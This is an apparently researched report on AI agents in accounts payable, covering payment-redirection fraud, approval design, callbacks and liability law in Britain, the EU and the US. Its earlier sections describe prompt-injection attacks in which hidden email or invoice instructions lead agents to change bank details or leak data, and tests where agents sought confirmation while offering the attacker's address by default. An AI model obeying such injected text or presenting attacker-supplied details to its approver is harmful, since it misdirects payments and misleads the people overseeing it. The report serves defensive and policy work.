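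PYMNTS's *One AI Agent, 2,395 Payments. Still No Final Say* distinguishes preparing a payment from having the authority to send it. An agent can validate the invoice, check the terms and put the payment in the right batch. People may come to handle only exceptions, such as a supplier that suddenly changes its bank account, an unusually large invoice or a payee the firm has never paid. This division of work is sensible as long as the software identifies the exceptions from the firm's records. If the agent decides what counts as an exception, it may not flag a fraudulent payment when it has been deceived.

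### What human approval adds

Asking a person to confirm a payment may add very little protection. Patlan and colleagues, most of them at Princeton University, tested agents whose instructions required explicit confirmation before any financial transaction. In *When Your AI Assistant Gets Gaslit*, a summary on the university's AI blog, d'Oleire Uquillas reports that the agent would ask for permission but still offer the attacker's address as the default. A user who clicked "confirm" would have approved a payment to the attacker.

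The detailed results are more mixed than the summary. On basic transfers, the instruction cut the success rate of attacks on Claude Sonnet 3.5 from 78% to 18%. On the tasks with the most manipulative attacks, 60% to 89% still succeeded, depending on the model. Claude Sonnet 3.5 also completed only three of 25 honest transfer tasks with the instruction, compared with 21 without it, probably in part because an agent that stops to ask finishes neither the user's task nor the attacker's.

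These models are old, and the "confirmation" was only an instruction that the model could fail to follow. A firm should put the approval step in the payment software, where the agent can't skip it. That fixes the missing question but not the false default. An approver who sees only the details the agent filled in has nothing independent to check them against.

The protection that approval gives also depends on what the user approves. Dongol compares an agent whose user approves the next use of a tool with one whose user approves the exact content of the action. An injected action can use up the first kind of approval, which the user meant for something else, while the second kind lets only an action with the approved content go ahead. At the invented firm, an employee should approve a transfer of $48,000 to a particular account, and any later change to the amount or the account should cancel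 the approval. This protects the account number from being changed after approval, but it doesn't help if the number was already false when the employee approved it.

### What the approver needs to see

*When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow* (Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues, 2026) tested how the design of an approval screen affects the approver's decision. In the main example, a user asks an agent to reconcile supplier invoices and send an outside auditor only the summary totals. An injected instruction leads the agent to copy the full invoice data into a file, which it then asks permission to send to the auditor. The recipient and the tool are permitted and the file name looks normal, so the approver can't see the problem without knowing how the agent made the file.

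Eighty volunteers each made 12 decisions, half of them about unsafe requests. Each volunteer used one of four screens.

| What the approver saw | Unsafe requests approved | Legitimate requests approved | Median time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A short description of the action | 55.0% | 91.7% | 16.3 seconds |
| The exact details of the action | 43.3% | 90.0% | 23.4 seconds |
| The details, the user's original limits and a full log | 32.5% | 87.5% | 38.6 seconds |
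| The same facts, with a statement of the combined effect | 24.2% | 85.8% | 33.2 seconds |

Volunteers approved fewer unsafe requests when they saw more information, but they took about 20 seconds longer and refused a few more legitimate requests. Even with the best screen, they approved almost a quarter of the unsafe requests. The advantage of the last screen over the full log is uncertain, because the statistical interval for the difference includes zero. The volunteers came from social media and may differ from trained accounts staff.

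Hossain and colleagues recommend showing the user's original restriction word for word, the exact action, its combined effect, and links to the evidence. The facts should come from a separate recorder and not from the agent's own account of its work. Applied to a change of bank details, their advice would put these items in front of the approver:

- the account now on file and the proposed new one, both taken directly from the accounting system;
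- the source of the new number, such as "email received Tuesday", with the sender's full address;
- the payments that would go to the new account, including Friday's $48,000;
- the callback record, with the name of the employee who called, the number dialled and the contact's answer.

Without the callback record, the approver would have an accurate history of how an unverified number reached the screen. That history is still useful because it shows that the only evidence for the number is an email.

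The Princeton result also suggests leaving the new account number blank on the callback form, so that an agent can't bias the employee's answer by filling it in first. The employee types in the digits the supplier reads out, and software can then compare them with the number in the request.

Approvers also get tired. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) compares two hypothetical systems, one that sends its reviewer five requests a day and one that sends five hundred. The second nominally has more oversight, but its reviewer is more likely to approve a malicious request. *Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents that handle computer files and found that user review contributed to 105 of them. In 80 cases the user had switched on automatic approval, and in 31 the prompt was uninformative. The reports concern files, not payments, but an accounts clerk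 with a long queue is similarly tempted to approve requests without checking them.

An agent should ask for approval less often and in proportion to the risk. *Securing Computer-Use Agents* (2026) recommends logging low-risk steps and requiring a preview or explicit approval for high-impact ones. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes two products with graded oversight. OpenAI's Operator, an earlier agent, asked for confirmation before some actions, required active supervision on sensitive sites such as email, and refused some high-risk tasks. Amazon's Bedrock Agents can hand control back to a person, who may correct the details of an action before it proceeds. Handing back control suits a change of bank details better than a yes-or-no question does, because the person has to supply information from the callback.

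### Who should make the callback?

The safest person to make the callback is an employee who didn't enter the request and who takes the phone number from the firm's own directory. The agent can do most of the preparation by putting the change on hold, finding the supplier's record and opening a callback task. The phone number on that task must come straight from the directory, because an agent that has read the fraudulent email could supply the criminal's number, just as an agent supplied the attacker's address in the Princeton tests.

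Software companies are starting to automate the work around bank detail changes. SiliconANGLE (2026) reports that AppZen sells agents for accounts payable mailboxes, with a template for "bank change verification". The agents read the message, look up records, compare the request with company policy and take action. These checks can show that a request is unusual or incomplete, but not that the supplier made it. A company buying such an agent should therefore ask whether the template includes contacting the supplier, and who does so.

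There is little published guidance on whether an AI voice agent may place the verification call. ProcureDesk's advice suggests that it should not, because the advice keeps bank changes with people and requires verification outside the original channel. But a voice agent would not tire of making the calls, and it could dial a number it cannot choose.

The objections are stronger for now. A model would have to interpret whatever the supplier's contact says, as it does any other outside text. The contact may also refuse to discuss bank details with a synthetic voice, and reasonably so, because fraudsters often use the phone. A firm that wants to try a voice agent should keep it separate from the agent that reads the mail, record the call and have an employee listen to the answer before approving the change, though this saves little work compared with having the employee make the call.

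### The $48,000 email, control by control

Suppose the invented firm has connected an agent to its mailbox and accounting program, and Tuesday's email comes from the supplier's hijacked mailbox. The email might only state that the supplier has a new account, or it might also include an instruction for the agent to update the record at once.

| Control | Plain deception | Prompt injection |
|---|---|---|
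| Mail filter and removal of hidden text | Probably misses it | May stop it |
| Training against injection | Little or no effect | Makes success less likely |
| Reader without tools | Passes on the false number | Blocks the instruction, but may pass on the false number |
| CaMeL with a rule against account numbers from email | Stops it | Stops it |
| No agent access to bank details in the master file | Stops the agent, but an employee could still make the change | Same |
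| Payments only to independently verified accounts | Stops it | Stops it |
| $5,000 cap on payments by the agent | Holds this payment for review | Holds this payment for review |
| Approval based on the agent's summary | Weak | Weak |
| Callback to the number on file | Stops it | Stops it |

The entries apply when the firm has set up each control properly. They are based on how the controls work, because no one has published a test of this email against all of them.

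On Tuesday morning the filter lets the plain version through because the sender's address is genuine and the text contains nothing odd. The reading model extracts the new account number correctly. If the firm relied only on filtering, training and the separate reader, the false number would now go into the supplier's record unflagged.

The controls work better against the version of the email that contains an instruction. The filter may remove the instruction, the model may ignore it, and the reader has no tool to carry it out. But the email still contains the false account number, so the firm still faces the plain version of the fraud even if the instruction fails.

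Both cases follow the same steps once something proposes the change. The agent can't edit the bank details, so the software creates a callback task and keeps the old account on file. An employee phones the supplier's accounts clerk on the number in the directory. The clerk knows nothing about a new bank, so the employee rejects the change and warns the supplier about its mailbox. On Friday, the firm pays $48,000 into the right account, on time.

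If the supplier had really changed banks, the employee would have typed in the number the clerk read out, a colleague would have approved the match, and Friday's payment would have gone to the new account.

### What the controls cost

Controls on bank details use up only a small part of the time that automation saves. Suppose a firm has 300 suppliers, one in 20 changes banks each year, and each callback takes 20 minutes, including the record and second approval. With these invented figures, the firm would spend five hours a year on 15 calls. PYMNTS reports that one customer of the software company Coupa spent about $27 running a payments agent and saved an estimated $2,000 of staff time in one week. The customer made this estimate and the vendor publicized it, but even a much smaller saving would pay for the calls.

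The delay caused by checking can matter more than the hours spent on it. A firm that can't reach the supplier in time has to pay late or use an old account that the supplier may be about to close. A firm that regularly pays new recipients, such as an insurer settling claims, would also make far more checks than a manufacturer with 300 steady suppliers. For a firm like the insurer, the objection by Patlan and colleagues that approved lists are impractical is serious, and automated checks by banks become more attractive.

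Requiring approval for every action uses up the time the agent was supposed to save and tires the people who need to catch dangerous requests. A firm gets more protection for the same effort by letting the agent read, match and draft freely, but not set the destination account for a payment on its own.

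## Who bears the loss when an agent pays a fraudster?

The organisation that uses the agent will usually bear the loss, unless it can recover the money from its bank, its supplier or its insurer. The rules it would rely on concern payments by people, and no court appears to have ruled yet on a payment by a deceived AI agent. In Britain the outcome is likely to depend on whether the organisation consented to the payment, and in the United States on what it agreed with its bank.

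### Did the customer consent?

In *AI is Becoming a Fraud Intermediary. Are Payment Rules Ready?*, published on 2 December 2026, Arzu Abbasova of the Royal United Services Institute, a British security think tank, illustrates the problem with a hypothetical very small business that lets an agent settle routine invoices below £1,000. A fraudster emails an invoice containing hidden instructions to use new bank details, and the agent pays. The owner has not clicked on anything or approved the payment.

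British law gives customers one route to a refund for payments they did not authorise and another for payments a fraudster tricked them into authorising. Abbasova worries that this business could qualify for neither.

The first route to a refund comes from *The Payment Services Regulations 2017*. A payment is authorised only if the payer consented to it, or to a series of payments that includes it. Under regulation 67, the payer can consent beforehand, but must do so in the form and by the procedure agreed with the bank. If the payer did not consent, the bank must refund the money by the end of the business day after it learns of the payment, unless it has reasonable grounds to suspect the payer of fraud.

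The bank can argue that the owner consented in advance by giving the agent the job of paying invoices. The regulations support this argument because they do not require a person to approve each payment. Deception also does not cancel a person's consent. In *Philipp v Barclays Bank* (2023), the UK Supreme Court held that a bank must normally carry out a customer's clear instruction to pay, even if a fraudster deceived the customer into giving it.

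The owner can reply that this payment was outside what they had agreed to. Abbasova distinguishes authority to pay existing suppliers at verified bank details from wider discretion to choose who gets paid. If the agent had only the narrower authority, a payment to a stranger's account exceeded it. In Pinsent Masons' *‘High’ priority to establish agentic payment protocols, says UK Treasury* (2026), the firm's Malcolm Dowden also treats the scope of the agent's authority as the core issue, because a court can't allocate liability until it knows whether the agent exceeded it.

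Regulation 67 makes the owner's argument harder because the payment order arrived with valid credentials, through the procedure the bank had agreed with its customer. The bank never saw the limits the owner had typed into the agent's settings, so a court might decide that those limits don't affect consent. But when a customer denies authorising a payment, the bank has to prove that it authenticated and recorded the payment correctly. A record that someone used the customer's credentials is not necessarily enough to prove authorisation.

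The type of attack could matter too, though this is an inference and not settled law. In a prompt injection, the agent departs from its task at an outsider's request, which helps the owner argue that it exceeded its authority. To make that argument, the owner would need the original email and a log of what the agent read and did. An agent that is simply deceived still does the job it was given but gets a fact wrong, much like the deceived customer in *Philipp*.

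An owner who gives an agent their banking password may also be liable for the loss. Customers must take all reasonable steps to keep their credentials safe, and those who fail to do so through gross negligence are liable for the full amount of an unauthorised payment. The law firm Ashurst says bank contracts usually restrict sharing credentials too, and suggests that companies offering payment agents look for designs that keep credentials away from the agent.

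Larger businesses may have even weaker rights. A customer that is not a consumer, a charity or a microenterprise can agree with its bank to drop the rule on what the bank must prove and the rule that limits the customer's liability for unauthorised payments. They cannot drop the bank's duty to refund an unauthorised payment, but a firm that has given up the rule on proof may find it much harder to show that a payment was unauthorised.

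### Was a consumer deceived?

If the owner did authorise the payment, the business has to rely on the second route, the reimbursement scheme for authorised push payment (APP) scams. It applies to payments made since 7 October 2024 over Faster Payments between accounts in the UK. The Payment Systems Regulator's *Specific Direction 20 (July 2024)* (2024) defines an APP scam as dishonest conduct used to "manipulate, deceive or persuade a consumer" into sending money to an account they don't control. The recipient or purpose must also differ from what the consumer intended.

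On a narrow reading, the scheme does not cover the hypothetical business, because the fraudster manipulated software rather than persuading the owner, who never saw the invoice.

A wider reading also fits the text. "Consumer" here includes microenterprises (businesses with fewer than ten staff and a turnover or balance sheet of no more than €2 million). A company can be deceived only through whoever acts for it, so one could argue that deceiving its agent is a way of deceiving the company. The regulator also wanted the scheme to push the payments industry to invest in fraud prevention, and that reason applies whether the invoice fooled a person or a program. But companies have until now acted through people, which weakens the argument. The direction's opening recital refers to deceiving "someone", which doesn't settle the matter, and a recital carries less weight than a definition.

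The direction requires the payer's "explicit consent" to the payment or series of payments, while regulation 67 requires only consent. A bank could therefore argue that a vague instruction to an agent authorised the payment under the regulations but did not bring it within the scheme. It is unclear how a court would treat that argument.

| | Deceiving the agent counts as deceiving the consumer | It does not count |
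|---|---|---|
| **The owner's consent covered the payment** | Refund under the 2024 scheme | No refund by either route |
| **The owner's consent did not cover it** | Refund under the 2017 regulations | Refund under the 2017 regulations |

The business bears the whole loss only if both the bank's reading of consent and the narrow reading of deception apply (the top right-hand cell). Each reading is plausible by itself, so Abbasova is right to treat the gap as a practical risk.

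The scheme also caps refunds at £85,000, according to the law firm Mishcon de Reya, and lets banks deduct up to £100 from each claim, according to Bird & Bird, another law firm. It does not protect customers who acted fraudulently, or who failed to meet its standard of caution through gross negligence. Banks might argue that letting an agent pay new accounts unchecked is grossly negligent, but this exception was written with people who ignore warnings in mind.

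The invented firm would probably be too big for the scheme, since most companies with 300 suppliers have at least ten employees. If it were British and lost the $48,000, it would have no claim under the scheme, whether a clerk or an agent made the mistake. The uncertainty about deceived software matters most to very small businesses, which have the least staff time to check invoices and perhaps the most reason to use an agent.

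### What British regulators are considering

HM Treasury's *Modernising Payment Services Regulation Consultation* (2026), published on 14 July, notes that the 2017 regulations predate modern AI and asks whether the provisions on consent, authentication and liability for unauthorised payments need updating for agents. It does not propose a rule for agents. The consultation closed on 6 October, according to Simmons & Simmons' *Modernising Payment Services Regulation HM Treasury Consultation* (2026).

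In a speech that month, reported by Pinsent Masons, Bank of England governor Andrew Bailey explained why ordinary agency law is a poor fit for AI agents. A principal is normally responsible for what an agent does within its remit, and the agent is responsible if it goes beyond that remit. An AI agent can't take on that responsibility because it has no legal personality. Bailey asked whether it is better seen as a tool, with its owner "fully liable for all that is done and not done". There would then be no dispute about the limits of the agent's authority, but Bailey warned that owners might have to constrain their agents in ways that hold back innovation.

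Treating the agent as a tool would make the law simpler, but it would not necessarily leave the owner with the loss. Lawmakers could treat the agent's payment as the owner's act and deception of the agent as deception of the owner. The small business would then qualify for the reimbursement scheme on the same terms as if its owner had paid the invoice personally.

The Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), which regulates British financial firms, is working on its own framework for agents' identity, delegated authority and accountability, according to PYMNTS's *UK's FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026). A review for the FCA by its executive director Sheldon Mills concluded that consumers must be able to give agents authority that is bounded, revocable and verifiable, according to the law firm Addleshaw Goddard. Verifiable limits would help with the problem under regulation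 67, because a bank could check an agent's limits and refuse a payment that broke them.

For now, banks must decide for themselves whether to accept payments instructed by an AI agent. The FCA published its expectations in November in *Our approach to Agentic AI* (2026). According to Albu's *FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (2026), the regulator asks firms to consider whether they should accept such payments at all, and what liabilities they would take on by doing so. *Agentic AI and the rewiring of payment regulation*, in Solicitors Journal, found no specific guidance on who is liable when an agent helps to initiate a payment.

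### The European Union

The same question about advance consent arises in EU countries, because Britain's 2017 regulations put an EU directive into British law. The EU is replacing that directive with a new Payment Services Directive and Payment Services Regulation, which HM Treasury described as provisionally agreed when the British consultation opened in July 2026.

The political agreement, which negotiators reached in November 2025, makes banks refund customers who lose money to a fraudster posing as the bank. Payment redirection fraudsters usually pose as a supplier or an executive, so this refund right would not help their victims, whether a person or an AI agent read the email.

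The payee name check offers payers more protection. Under the EU's rules on instant payments, a bank that fails to make the check must refund the payer if the money goes to the wrong account as a result. If the bank warns of a mismatch and the payer goes ahead, the bank is not liable. These rules raise an awkward question about agents, because the agent may be the only one that reads the warning. A firm's payment software should stop and show any mismatch to an employee.

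### American business payments

In the United States, most business transfers fall under Article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. It covers the wires and ACH credits that firms use to pay suppliers, but generally not consumers' electronic payments, which federal law protects separately.

A court would first ask whether the firm authorised the payment order, either directly or under the law of agency. In ordinary payment redirection, the firm did authorise it, because an employee with authority sent the order. The fraudster's lie about the account does not change that, so the firm has no claim against its bank for an unauthorised payment.

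Under section 4A-202, the firm is bound by an order it did not authorise if the bank followed their agreed security procedure, such as a login with a code from a separate device, in good faith and the procedure was commercially reasonable. The firm can shift the loss back to the bank under section 4A-203 if it can prove that the order came neither from someone it had entrusted with payments nor from someone who got in through the firm's own systems.

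An agent that pays from the firm's account will normally have passed the security procedure, since the firm set it up to do so. The firm could argue that an agent under a fraudster's control acted without authority. That argument would be difficult to make under section 4A-203, because the fraudster got in through the firm's mailbox and agent. No court has tested this reasoning on an AI agent, but it suggests that American businesses have less room than British ones to argue about consent.

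Section 4A-202 also lets a customer restrict which payment orders its bank may accept. The bank must follow the customer's written instructions if they don't conflict with the agreement between them and arrive in time for the bank to act on them. The invented firm could instruct its bank in writing to pay only accounts on an approved list. If the bank then accepted an order to pay a different account, it could not rely on the security procedure to hold the firm to that order. A limit in the agent's own settings would not prevent the bank from relying on the procedure.

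Digital Royalty's *US Banks Put AI Agent Losses on Customers* (2026) reports that Citi, PNC and Citizens told American customers in November that they are responsible for what outside AI agents do in their accounts. This is a second-hand report from a British software company, so a firm should read its own account terms. RUSI notes that Jamie Dimon, the head of JPMorgan, had warned customers in October to understand the risk of a "liability transfer".

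### When the name and the number disagree

A defrauded firm may also try to sue the bank that received the money, since that bank knew whose account it was. Under section 4A-207, however, the receiving bank has no duty to check that the name and account number match, and it can rely on the number alone unless it knows that they belong to different people.

*Studco v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* shows how hard that is to overcome. Studco, a metal fabricator, regularly bought steel from Olympic Steel. Quimbee's *Studco Building Systems US, LLC v. 1st Advantage Federal Credit Union* recounts how a hacker got into Olympic's email system and emailed Studco to say that Olympic had changed banks. The email had many errors and warning signs, but Studco asked for the new details without questioning the change. It then sent ACH payments to a 1st Advantage account that did not belong to Olympic.

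A trial court ordered the credit union to pay Studco more than $550,000. The Fourth Circuit, a federal appeals court, reversed that judgment on 26 March 2025. Woods Rogers' *Depository Institution Not Liable in ACH Fraud Case* explains that the credit union was protected because it had no "actual knowledge" of the mismatch. Its software had flagged mismatched names, but no employee had reviewed the warnings. The law firm Katten reads the decision as confirming that financial institutions typically have no duty to investigate such mismatches.

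The rule gives a receiving bank little reason to review its own warnings, since it could become liable by learning of a mismatch. Nacha's 2026 fraud monitoring rules, however, encourage banks to review more warnings, so their employees may more often know about a mismatch.

Studco asked the Supreme Court to review the decision. In *Brief in Opposition*, Bredehoft and Pratt (2025) argued for the credit union that the case raised only an issue of Virginia law. Section 4A-207 is worded much the same in other states, but their courts can interpret it differently.

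Agents change very little in this part of the law. The credit union won because of what it didn't know, and that reasoning doesn't depend on who read the email at Studco. It would presumably also have won if an agent had accepted the new account number.

### The supplier still wants its money

A firm that pays a fraudster has not paid its supplier. In the $48,000 example, the supplier delivered the parts and will send a payment reminder. If the fraudster wrote from the supplier's hijacked mailbox, the firm will object that the supplier failed to keep the mailbox secure.

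*Beau Townsend Ford v. Don Hinds Ford* was a dispute of this kind between two car dealers. Don Hinds agreed to buy 20 Ford Explorers from Beau Townsend for about $736,000. A hacker used a Beau Townsend manager's email account to tell Don Hinds to wire the money to a different bank account, and Don Hinds did so. Beau Townsend had handed over the cars and received no payment.

The trial court ordered Don Hinds to pay again. In 2018 the Sixth Circuit, another federal appeals court, sent the case back for a trial on the facts. It held that the dealer in the better position to prevent the fraud should bear the loss, and that a court could divide it if both had been careless. The opinion is unpublished, so later courts do not have to follow it.

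This approach leaves more room than Article 4A for arguments about agents. A supplier could argue that the buyer let an agent change the bank details without a callback, which is standard practice. The buyer could reply that the supplier failed to secure its mailbox. A buyer with a callback log would be in a much stronger position, whether a clerk or an agent first read the email. These are inferences from a case about people.

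### Can software bind its owner?

American law has addressed part of this question since 1999. The Uniform Electronic Transactions Act, which nearly every state has adopted, defines an "electronic agent" as a program that acts or responds without a person's review. Such programs can form a contract even if nobody was aware of their actions. The federal E-SIGN Act also recognises contracts made through electronic agents, as long as the agent's action is legally attributable to the person it would bind.

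Both laws exclude matters governed by Article 4A, so they don't decide whether a payment order binds a firm. But they could matter for the correspondence before the payment. If a buyer asked about a new account and the supplier's email agent wrongly confirmed it, the buyer might argue that the agent's answer binds the supplier. The supplier could reply that a statement of fact is not a contract, so the outcome is uncertain.

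The official commentary to the 1999 act treats an electronic agent as a tool whose user is responsible for the results, which resembles Bailey's suggestion. The commentary also anticipated programs that could learn and act autonomously, and left courts to adapt the definition of an electronic agent. PYMNTS's *AI Agents Can Move Money, But They Can’t Pay for Their Mistakes* (2026) notes that an agent can't be legally responsible under current American law.

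A firm might instead blame the company that made the agent. Its chances of recovering the money depend mainly on their contract, and software contracts commonly limit the seller's liability. According to Solicitors Journal, a purchase made by an agent involves model developers and the businesses that deploy agents, as well as the three parties in an ordinary purchase. The law firm Freshfields (2026) discusses sharing the risk by contract and notes that the terms must fit the parties' duties under data protection law. Large institutions can negotiate such terms, but a small business that buys a subscription usually can't.

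### What crime insurance covers

Insurance cover can also depend on consent. In *Mississippi Silicon Holdings v. Axis Insurance*, a manufacturer paid about $1 million into a fraudulent account after receiving an email that appeared to come from its Russian supplier. Its policy covered up to $1 million for computer transfer fraud, but only if the money left "without the Insured Entity's knowledge or consent". Cover for social engineering fraud was limited to $100,000. The Fifth Circuit held in 2021 that only the $100,000 cover applied, because the company's employees had approved the transfers.

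If an agent had made the payments without any employee knowing, the manufacturer could have claimed the larger sum by arguing that it neither knew of the payments nor consented to them. The insurer would probably have answered that the company consented when it put the agent in charge of payments, as British banks can argue. If a policy defines social engineering as deceiving an *employee*, an insurer could reject a claim for the larger sum because the company consented, and a claim for social engineering because no employee was deceived.

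Some crime policies pay for a fraudulent change of bank details only if the firm verified the change first, for example by a callback. A firm that skips the call can lose the money and be unable to claim for it. The same could happen if an agent records a call that nobody made. Before an agent handles supplier records, a firm should ask its insurer in writing whether the policy covers payments made by software, whether an employee has to make the call, and what record the insurer will accept as proof.
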